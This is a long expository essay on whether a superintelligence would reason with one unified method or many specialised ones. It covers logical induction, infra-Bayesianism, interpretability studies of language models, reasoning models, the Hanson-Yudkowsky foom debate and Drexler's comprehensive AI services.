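The superintelligence can score its rain forecasts every day, but it may never find out whether its conjecture is true. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty that thinking alone could settle. One of their examples is whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

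Coherence doesn't allow uncertainty of this kind, so earlier proposals required it only after the reasoner has proved that one statement implies another. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't determine which credences the reasoner should have before finding the proof. They instead relax the Dutch book argument, requiring only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money.

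They imagine a market that opens once a day. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. On day n, for example, the list might include every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner then sets a price for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.

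The reasoner must buy and sell at these prices. It trades with computer programs, called traders, that read the history of prices and return orders. The time a trader takes to compute its orders for day n can grow no faster than some power of n. This limit, known as polynomial time, rules out a trader that searches through every possible proof each day.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains don't. The possible values of its shares come from every assignment of true and false that fits the statements proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents per share. Afterwards every share is worth $1, so its gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

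Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. In an example from *Logical Induction*, the axioms imply that at least one of two statements is true but don't settle which. A trader buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the theorem prover shows that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least $10. If the trader could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market.

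### How traders set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet this criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders and considers one more each day. It limits each trader's losses and scales down its trades according to its place in the list, so that the total stays finite. It then adds all the orders together, as if they came from one large trader, and finds prices at which that trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

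Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" would have no stable price. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

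Two traders with different knowledge can together set a price that neither could set alone. Suppose a slow program will print either 0 or 1. Trader A has studied similar programs and found that 70% of them print 0. It ignores "the program prints 1" and trades only in "the program prints 0", with an order of

10 × (0.70 − price of "prints 0") shares

where a negative number means selling. Trader B knows nothing about programs, but it knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. If their prices sum to less than $1, it buys equal amounts of both, and if they sum to more, it sells equal amounts of both.

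The market is stable when total orders for each statement are zero. Only B trades in "prints 1", so B must be making no trades, which means the prices sum to $1. A must then be making no trades either, so "prints 0" costs 70 cents and "prints 1" costs 30 cents. No trader had an opinion about whether the program would print 1, but the market price now implies a credence of 0.3 that it will.

Suppose a third trader thinks "prints 1" should cost 50 cents and orders half as many shares as A when the price is equally far from its estimate. If B trades heavily enough to keep the sum near $1, "prints 0" settles at about 63 cents. This is the average of 0.70 and 0.50 with weights of two thirds and one third, so the size of a trader's orders determines its weight.

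Each member of an ordinary mixture predicts the data, while a trader only has to find something wrong with the current prices. *Logical Induction* credits much of the method's success to this difference, since even a program that encodes just one logical relationship can improve the prices.

### What logical induction guarantees

Many results follow from the single criterion. If a price moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 each time, so every price must settle. In the limit the prices are coherent, because any lasting incoherence would give a trader unlimited profit.

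The market also learns patterns before the theorem prover can confirm them. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but slows down so quickly that checking its hundredth output would take centuries. The statement "output n is 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down for each n. For large enough n, the market gives this statement a high price by day n, even if the proof appears much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. Where no efficient program can find a pattern, the market learns frequencies instead. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, it will assign a probability of about 10% to a particular one being a 7.

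The market never becomes certain of a statement that the axioms don't settle. If the price of such a statement fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents when the price was below 50 cents, another for 25 cents when it was below 25 cents, and so on, risking only $1 in total for a potentially unlimited gain. Because the market stays uncertain in this way, a logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that meets the criterion, can also learn from observation. If the language includes symbols for unobserved bits, the limiting prices give every sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. A single market could include statements about both mathematics and the pixels of a webcam, so it could in principle forecast rain and assess the conjecture.

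But these guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could change the prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days and they would still satisfy the criterion, so the market could price a false statement at $1 today. No program can calculate in general how long it will take for the price of a provable statement to come close to $1. Such a program could be used to determine which statements of arithmetic are provable, and that would solve the halting problem.

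Garrabrant and colleagues call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm runs very slowly and cannot focus on one question, such as the superintelligence's conjecture. It also violates the Gaifman condition on credences in general statements. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach credences that meet this condition while also avoiding unjustified certainty and satisfying even a weak form of coherence.

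It can also be hard to see why a price changes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, concedes that the updating mechanism "is not very transparent" and says there may be a more principled way to understand each step.

### Theories as traders

In 2026 Ngo proposed logical induction as a starting point for a formal theory of how science works. He had criticised it for assigning credences to propositions, but later decided he had overlooked the traders. Traders resemble the models he prefers, and a trader's wealth resembles a measure of how true a model is. Like a scientific theory, a trader can make predictions about one subject and none about the rest. Traders also don't compete to be the one true hypothesis, and Ngo thinks an ideal reasoner would have many of them specialising in different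 domains.

Ngo describes four gaps between this market and science. The first is in how they treat old evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and the explanation counted strongly in the theory's favour. In the market, a new trader earns nothing for explaining the past. Solomonoff induction gives full credit for old evidence, because it penalises any hypothesis that needs extra bits to fit the data. Ngo thinks science lies in between. Scientists can't reliably measure the complexity of their theories, so they give some credit for fitting old evidence but more for successful predictions.

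Ngo's second gap is that a trader needn't contain a model of anything. Trader B, for example, made sure that two prices summed to $1 without knowing what the program did. Ngo expects traders with good models to earn the most in the long run, but has no proof.

The third is that scientists build new theories out of old ones. If they correct one mistake in a successful theory, the new version keeps most of the old one's credibility. The algorithm goes through all possible programs, so a corrected trader has to start again. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to or invest in one another, though he isn't sure whether this would be an important addition or a distraction.

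A theory's wealth doesn't measure how true it is. If a mostly true theory's wealth were split equally among ten slightly different versions, each would have a tenth of the money, though all would still be mostly true. A trader that bets against the consensus can also become richer than one that is right more often but agrees with everyone else.

One commenter went further and argued that wealth in logical induction is arbitrary, because the proof works for any computable list of traders and a trader's place in the list determines its share of the budget. The starting shares are arbitrary, but the algorithm also uses a trader's record to limit its losses. A trader that has lost its budget can't trade any more, and one with secure gains can risk more. The algorithm still has to calculate every listed trader's orders, including those of traders with no money left. The commenter preferred a related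 design, the boundedly rational inductive agent, in which hypotheses bid for the right to make decisions and the agent doesn't run those that can't afford to bid.

Another commenter thought a single ideal could explain why science uses partial theories. The law of conservation of energy doesn't give the half-life of tritium, but nobody counts this against the law, because it is one part of a larger description of the world. A Solomonoff inductor could look for one complete hypothesis that happened to have separable parts. Human scientists have to develop the parts one at a time, and they estimate complexity poorly. One could then judge a method such as logical induction by how closely it approaches Solomonoff's ideal under those limits.

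This is a plausible account of physics, and it would mean that reasoners use many theories because their minds are limited. It works less well for mathematics. *Logical Induction* shows that its reasoner's limiting prices assign positive probability to all the axioms of arithmetic being true together, even if the reasoner starts without them. Solomonoff's prior assigns this zero probability when each bit represents whether a statement is true. So a reasoner can't get sensible credences about arithmetic just by updating that prior on one axiom after another.

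A third commenter objected to the phrase "scientific epistemology" because it suggests that science has only one. The commenter attributed to the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend the view that different fields reason differently and that there is nothing wrong with that. Ngo's market could partly accommodate this view, since its traders can use any efficient strategy, but bets would still be the standard for judging every field.

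### Updating without new evidence and hypotheses with gaps

When a logical inductor changes a price after further thought, it isn't updating on evidence in the usual sense. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already argued that a rational reasoner needn't always update by becoming certain of something. Suppose a blurred satellite image raises a reasoner's credence in an approaching front from 0.5 to 0.8. No sentence describes exactly what it saw, so it has nothing to become certain of. If it gives rain a probability of 0.9 with a front and 0.2 without one, its credence in rain should rise from 0.55 to

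0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Jeffrey called his broader view radical probabilism. It also allows changes in credence that don't follow this formula, such as those that come from thinking, but it requires a reasoner's credence today to equal the credence it expects to have later. If a reasoner expects its credence in rain to rise from 0.6 to 0.7 by tomorrow, a bookmaker could profit by buying a bet on rain from it today and selling the bet back tomorrow. Logical inductors approximately satisfy this condition in the long run, because their prices today come to match the prices they expect on a later day. Demski has defended radical probabilism, partly by appeal to logical induction, and thinks it should change what Bayesians count as a hypothesis. Ngo considers the change even larger, because a logical inductor doesn't assign credences to its traders as a Bayesian does to hypotheses.

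In infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, a hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can be incomplete. For example, "every second bit is 0" corresponds to all the distributions in which every second bit is certain to be 0, whatever they imply about the others. The reasoner evaluates each action by its worst expected result across the set. It can therefore learn and use this pattern even if no hypothesis on its list describes the remaining bits.

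An infra-Bayesian can make different decisions from a mixture of specialists. Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 and getting wet a loss of 4. The reasoner has two equally weighted hypotheses. The first gives rain a probability of 0.1 today. The second applies only to days with weather fronts, and today has none, so it allows any probability of rain. A mixture of specialists uses only the first hypothesis today, so the expected loss without an umbrella is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the reasoner leaves the umbrella at home. An infra-Bayesian uses both and assumes the worst case the second allows, which is certain rain. The expected loss without an umbrella is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.2, so the reasoner takes it.

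### Whether the combining rule is the real framework

One could conclude that the combining rule is the unified framework and the specialists are just its contents. The answer depends on whether the question is about the standard, the method or the machinery.

A mixture has a single standard because every specialist in it is scored by the same loss. The same is true of a logical inductor, whose prices must not be exploitable by any efficient trader, whatever subject the trader specializes in. This lets knowledge of programs and knowledge of logic affect the same price.

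The mixture counts as one method because it takes in evidence and returns a credence, but it also contains many, because each specialist does the same. By that standard, a program that ran a simulation for questions about weather and a proof search for questions about mathematics would also be one method. It is more useful to ask what the methods share. The simulation and the proof search might share nothing, whereas in a mixture each specialist's influence depends on how the others perform. But most of the knowledge is still in the specialists, and a mixture of 16 forecasters has the same rule for combining them whether they are good or poor.

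The number of methods is also separate from the number of computers. The 16 forecasters could run on 16 computers or take turns on one without changing the combined forecast.

A reasoner also has to choose between combining rules, which could lead to the same kind of regress as deciding how long to spend choosing a strategy. For log loss, this regress is fairly harmless. If the reasoner is unsure which of four sets of starting weights to use for its 16 forecasters, it can mix the four mixtures. The result is an ordinary Bayesian mixture of 64 combinations, so it loses at most 6 bits more than the best forecaster, instead of 4. Another layer of four would add at most 2 more bits.

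But the reasoner can't choose its measure of loss in this way, because it needs one to update the weights. If it compares a Bayesian mixture with an infra-Bayesian rule by average loss, it has already chosen to judge them by the average rather than the worst case. The top layer also needs a source for its starting weights. In practice the regress ends because a physical reasoner starts with a program that its designers or its training gave it. That program may be a good choice, but the combining rule can't justify it.

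Logical induction leaves a similar choice open. Garrabrant and colleagues note that replacing polynomial-time traders with a more limited class would make the market faster but less able to detect patterns. The criterion therefore describes a family of reasoners, and a superintelligence would have to decide which member it had enough computing power to run.

A rule for combining credences also doesn't cover everything a reasoner does. Even if the market priced the claim "some route for the van takes less than four hours" very accurately, the superintelligence would still need a method for finding such a route.

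## What trained neural networks do inside

A designer chooses the rule that combines the methods in a mixture or a logical inductor, but nobody chooses such a rule directly for a neural network. Engineers choose the network's layout and a measure of error, and a training procedure then adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, to reduce the error. For a language model, this error is usually at first the log loss on the next token, which is a word or part of one. Such a network therefore starts with a single standard and a single piece of machinery by design. Researchers have to look inside it or analyse its behaviour to find out whether training also gives it a single method.

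This evidence supports only limited conclusions about a superintelligence. If one network solves a problem with many small rules, then training on a single objective can produce many methods. But it doesn't have to, and the rules may be worse than an algorithm that training never found. A superintelligence might also have far more weights and data, or come from a different procedure. Trends that hold as networks grow are a better guide than a finding about one network. Explanations of why a network learned its methods are also useful, because one can ask whether the same reasons would apply to a larger network.

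### Arithmetic with a collection of rules

Children learn one procedure for addition, working through the digits from right to left and carrying where necessary. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models learn such a procedure or memorise the answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all now old, on short problems such as 226 − 68.

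To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran a model on one problem and replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how far this moved the model from the first answer towards the second. In the smaller Llama, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each of the four operations.

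Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another type responds when the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a pattern.

Rules this crude can still give an exact answer because the network adds their scores, which has the effect of multiplying probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable answers and three rules, each of which multiplies the odds of the answers it favours by 100. One favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and the third favours numbers from 155 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three, and its probability rises to about 0.88. The narrowest rule alone would give it only 0.05. A Bayesian mixture of the three couldn't give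 it more than 0.05, since an average is never higher than the highest forecast in it.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by disabling all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems that fitted the type, and by less on problems that didn't. The other rules could often still pick out the answer, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall to zero. In Pythia, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they tested, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

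These results favour many methods over one, though the rules share a network that adds their outputs together. Most of the rules can't answer a question alone, unlike the heuristics that people use. There are two reasons for caution. The researchers defined the types of pattern themselves, and may have missed a more unified description. The models also process a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. A model that processes single digits might learn the procedure that children learn.

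In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, adds numbers. They found parallel paths, including one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95. The model still divides the work, but among fewer and more capable parts.

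Small networks that do only one kind of arithmetic can learn a proper algorithm. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a twelve-hour clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. Nikankin and colleagues cite several studies that found mathematical algorithms in such networks, but think it is unclear whether large general-purpose models work the same way. In one of those studies, Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could make it learn a different algorithm from the same data. Some networks ran more than one algorithm at once. So the data and the standard don't determine the method, even where a short exact rule exists.

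### Learning from examples in the input

A language model can also learn without any change to its weights. If its input contains a few English words with their French translations, it will usually translate the next English word. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have described it as Bayesian updating by a single predictor.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested this on tasks simple enough for the Bayesian answer to be calculated. In one task, they set up a collection of urns with different proportions of coloured balls. Each training sequence consisted of draws from one urn, and the network had to predict the next ball.

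They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assigns probability only to the urns in the training collection. The generalising predictor treats every possible mix of colours as equally probable, which makes it equivalent to Carnap's formula with λ equal to the number of colours. Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 80% red and the other 30% red. The predictors then assign these probabilities to the next ball being red.

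| Draws so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 red, 1 white | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 55 red, 45 white | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The last row is what we would expect from a new urn that is 55% red. The memorising predictor doesn't have that urn on its list, so it moves towards the 30% urn, which fits slightly better than the other urn on its list. But it does better than the generalising predictor on the training urns.

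With few urns, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number they generalised first and then, after more training, switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by treating training as a Bayesian comparison of the two predictors:

log odds of memorising over generalising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

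Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Because the memorising predictor stores every urn, its penalty rises with the number of urns. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the memorising predictor's better fit, and the network generalises. As N grows, the better fit outweighs the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed before the switch, with ΔL unchanged.

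The network's prediction should then be an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds. The researchers fitted only α, γ and an exponent that sets how heavily complexity counts. The model predicted the networks' outputs closely, including in conditions not used for fitting. On a linear regression task, for instance, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variation. It also correctly implied that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of urns.

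The account made new predictions that could have failed, so it does more than redescribe the networks' behaviour in Bayesian terms. It supports the strong Bayesian's claim that one standard can explain why several methods appear. It also counts against a single method, since the researchers needed both predictors to account for the behaviour. But it tells us little about the networks' machinery, because Wurgaft and colleagues didn't use the weights, and a network could produce these averages without containing two separate predictors.

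Some researchers had called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian, because the training data came only from the urns in the collection, and memorising is optimal for those urns. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that one should ask which assumptions would make the behaviour Bayesian. A prior that penalises complexity can favour generalising, even though generalising raises the loss on the training data. That penalty resembles the preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues found. But Wurgaft and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by fitting it to the networks, so they describe the networks' prior without showing that it is a good one.

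A network may also combine two predictors rather than choose between them. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that a network could solve either from information stored in its weights or from examples in its input. After long training, the network used an unexpected combination of the two. The strategies had competed during training, but they had also helped each other develop.

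In the urn experiments, networks with wider layers had a weaker penalty on complexity and memorised more. If this trend continued, a much larger system would keep more specialised knowledge, because its complexity penalty would be weaker still. A varied enough collection of tasks would work against this. With so many urns that the two predictors give almost the same answers, memorising would improve predictions very little, and the network might never switch to it. The experiments tested neither effect at anything like the size of a current language model.

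### Whether different networks become alike

Two networks could each use many methods and still resemble each other. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from text and another from images. A representation is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input, and can be thought of as the input's position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

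Researchers can compare two such spaces locally or globally. A local measure counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both. If a photograph of a cat is nearest to photographs of a lynx, a dog and a fox in one network, and to those of a dog, a lynx and a wolf in the other, two of the three match. A global measure compares the arrangement of all the items at once.

A network's size can distort both kinds of measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items, which breaks the link between the two networks, and counted only similarity above the level reached with shuffled items. The apparent global convergence then largely disappeared. Networks trained on different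 kinds of data still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

This correction is disputed. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for this selection can by itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. More fundamentally, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real agreement wouldn't show that networks have found a single underlying reality, because they could share spurious correlations.

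*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, makes the criticism most relevant to the choice between one method and many. The models were similar mainly in the stages that process the input, and not in the computations that turn it into an answer. They were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their common design.

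Convergence of representations is mainly evidence about how different machines organise information. Machines with similar representations could still use different methods of inference, just as two forecasters can apply different rules to the same weather map.

### A workspace that many processes share

Some neuroscientists think the human brain combines specialised processes through a "global workspace". On this theory, separate systems for vision, language and movement work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A small amount of information enters the workspace at any moment, and all the systems can use it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models.

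The Jacobian lens is a tool for finding the words that a language model is ready to produce, whether or not it produces them. For each token, it calculates which direction of change in the network's internal state would most raise the token's score, now or later in the text, on average over 1,000 texts. The tool is named after the matrix of derivatives it uses. The J-space is the set of states that combine a few of these directions.

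One of their prompts asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered 8, and the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, replacing the component produced the answer that matched the new one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. So this newer model seems to calculate in steps, although the lens doesn't show whether each step uses an algorithm or a collection of rules.

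A shared workspace should make the same item available to many processes. To test this, the researchers made the same replacement, such as "China" for "France", in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed to match the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The replacement worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may fail to find the model's representations of them.

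Other processes ran without the J-space. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width without any number words in the J-space, though numbers appeared there when someone asked how long a line was.

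Suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, at the strongest setting, reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Only about 25 J-space directions are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's state.

This is good evidence that a shared format connects different computations. It is weaker evidence that those computations are specialised processes as the theory defines them, because Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found clearly separate modules outside the J-space. The workspace isn't a separate part of the network either. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory for the brain, point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global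 Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the same units carry the J-space and everything else. They add that the network's design doesn't separate modules from a workspace, so that division must come from training.

The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and some of its readings make no sense to people. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that it favours directions with a particular kind of coherence as they pass through the network. They think this explains earlier results but take no position on whether such directions form a global workspace. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in J-space, meaning they arrange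 concepts in roughly the same pattern but along different axes.

A workspace also does a different job from the combining rules of a mixture or a market. It passes results between processes, but these experiments do not show that it weighs the processes by their record or makes their credences coherent. One experiment suggests a departure from Bayesian practice. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names in place of one word. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from just over a third of the way through the network, the state moved sharply towards one country or the other. A Bayesian reasoner with ambiguous evidence would keep some credence in both. But the comparison is loose, because an artificial blend of words is not the same as evidence for two hypotheses.

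Nobody yet knows how the workspace changes with the size of a model, but there is a reason to expect something like it in a superintelligence with many specialised methods. If 1,000 processes each had a private format, passing results directly between every pair would take 999,000 one-way translators. With a common format, each process would need only one translator in and one out, or 2,000 in total. The advantage of a common format grows with the number of processes.

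### Several perspectives in one chain of reasoning

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason by simulating a dialogue between different perspectives. On this account, a model can check a step or go back to an earlier one by having one simulated speaker answer another.

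In controlled experiments, models used more of this conversational style when they were rewarded only for accurate reasoning. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those trained on monologues. So rewarding a model by a single standard can encourage several lines of thought in one network. This is evidence that one network can use several methods, although one could equally describe the whole dialogue as a single method with internal checks.

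The simulated speakers also share one set of weights, so they may make the same mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If the three always agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The benefit of several perspectives therefore depends on how much their judgments differ, and giving the speakers different voices doesn't guarantee different judgments.

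It is also hard to tell how much of the reasoning takes place in the text. Dehaene and Naccache recall that, in earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the sum. But written steps can contribute to the reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space in Sonnet 4.5, the model's score on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They suggest that the text partly replaced the workspace by holding intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to carry internally.

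## One general system or many specialised ones

A single language model can now translate, write programs and solve equations with one set of weights. In 2008, before such a system existed, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world put together, a jump they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their posts and adds a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

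They disagreed about speed largely because they disagreed about what makes a mind capable. If capability comes mostly from a good general design, one system could become good at almost everything. But if it consists of many separate skills and facts, even a superintelligence would have to gather them piece by piece.

### Architecture and content

Hanson calls these two sources of capability "architecture" and "content". According to Issawiki's *Architecture*, he defines a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important and least modular features. For a weather forecaster, facts about local winds would be content, and the rule for learning from past forecasts would be architecture.

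Hanson thought content mattered far more. In 2010 he argued that a city works well when people get a great many details right, so he didn't believe any mathematical theory of cities could be deep enough to let someone who knew it build a far more valuable New York. He thought the same of minds, whose parts depend on one another as intricately as a city's residents do. Economists who study innovation also find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that widely useful improvements are rarer and need many others to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so Hanson thought a single insight was especially unlikely to improve all of it.

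His main example from AI was Douglas Lenat's work. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to revise the others. After a while it stopped finding useful changes. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and he started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements. Hanson found this reasoning plausible.

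Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program's memory with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well, but he expected Cyc to lose almost everything except some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. Language models later complicated the test, since they receive words as arbitrary numbers and learn from vast amounts of text how the words relate.

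Yudkowsky's evidence that a mind's architecture matters was mostly about humans. Human and chimpanzee brains have similar parts, yet only humans do science, so a fairly small change in design seems to have improved thinking in many fields at once. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor. People also make systematic reasoning errors, so a better design should be possible.

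Hanson had other explanations. Language let humans accumulate knowledge across generations, and this kind of culture brings little benefit until a species can support it, so a small biological difference could have had a large effect. Test scores might be correlated because of general brain chemistry, or because people with different talents tend to have children together. Any mind makes some errors because it has to give up some accuracy to save time and energy. In his 2011 summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson predicted that superintelligences would get their broad abilities "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

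It is hard to say which of them later AI supports, because neither "architecture" nor "content" clearly covers what a system learns. Issawiki asks which term applies to a simple learning algorithm that becomes skilled after a long time with data. The code for a small GPT-type model takes several hundred lines, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Such a system is simple if we count only what programmers wrote, but enormously complex if we count everything it uses to answer a question. Legg's theorem that a powerful predictor must be complex also leaves open whether the complexity comes from programmers or from training.

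### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days. It was also simpler than earlier versions, using a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions instead of a separate network for each.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson's view, a field's accumulated knowledge should prevent rapid gains, and a single laboratory shouldn't get far ahead because it needs parts that many other companies develop. Yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program had improved. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI and that its rapid progress had surprised him too.

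Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple tools. Computers have long had superhuman methods for sorting lists, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought the complexity of the most capable broad systems would be better evidence.

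His reply is stronger than it may look, because Go suits self-play unusually well. The rules are exact and every game has a clear winner, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs. A weather forecasting program can't learn about the atmosphere by playing against itself. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, first learned from human games. And when DeepMind extended its Go method to chess and shogi, it trained a separate network for each game, so one general learning method produced three specialised systems.

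### A collection of services

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected superintelligent ability to come from many services rather than one superintelligent agent. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* calls this "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited task, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, testing a system or monitoring it in use. Learning to do a task is a separate service from doing it.

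Suppose someone requests a delivery route. One service checks whether fuel matters as well as time, another writes a route planner, a third tests the planner on last month's deliveries, and a fourth monitors its performance. The planner can't forecast the weather, but the service that wrote it could also write a weather forecaster, so the collection can do a new task that most of its members can't.

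In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compares the choice between one general AI system and many specialised ones to the question of how large firms should be. A company tends to do a job itself when the job needs close coordination with its other work, and to buy it from outside when a contract can specify it clearly. Economists no longer share Marx and Engels's expectation that unregulated firms would merge into a few giants. Hanson thinks people who expect one unified AI make a similar mistake and also underestimate how much structure large software systems need.

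Drexler's critics, whom Hanson quotes, doubt that the work divides so neatly. Rohin Shah points out that in computer vision and language, networks trained on a whole task have done better than systems that engineers divided into parts. He expects services to come first, but he expects a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build one. Another critic argues that many complex tasks don't split into pieces, that services which need the same abilities would be more efficient to merge, and that combining services for a new task requires a broad understanding of the world.

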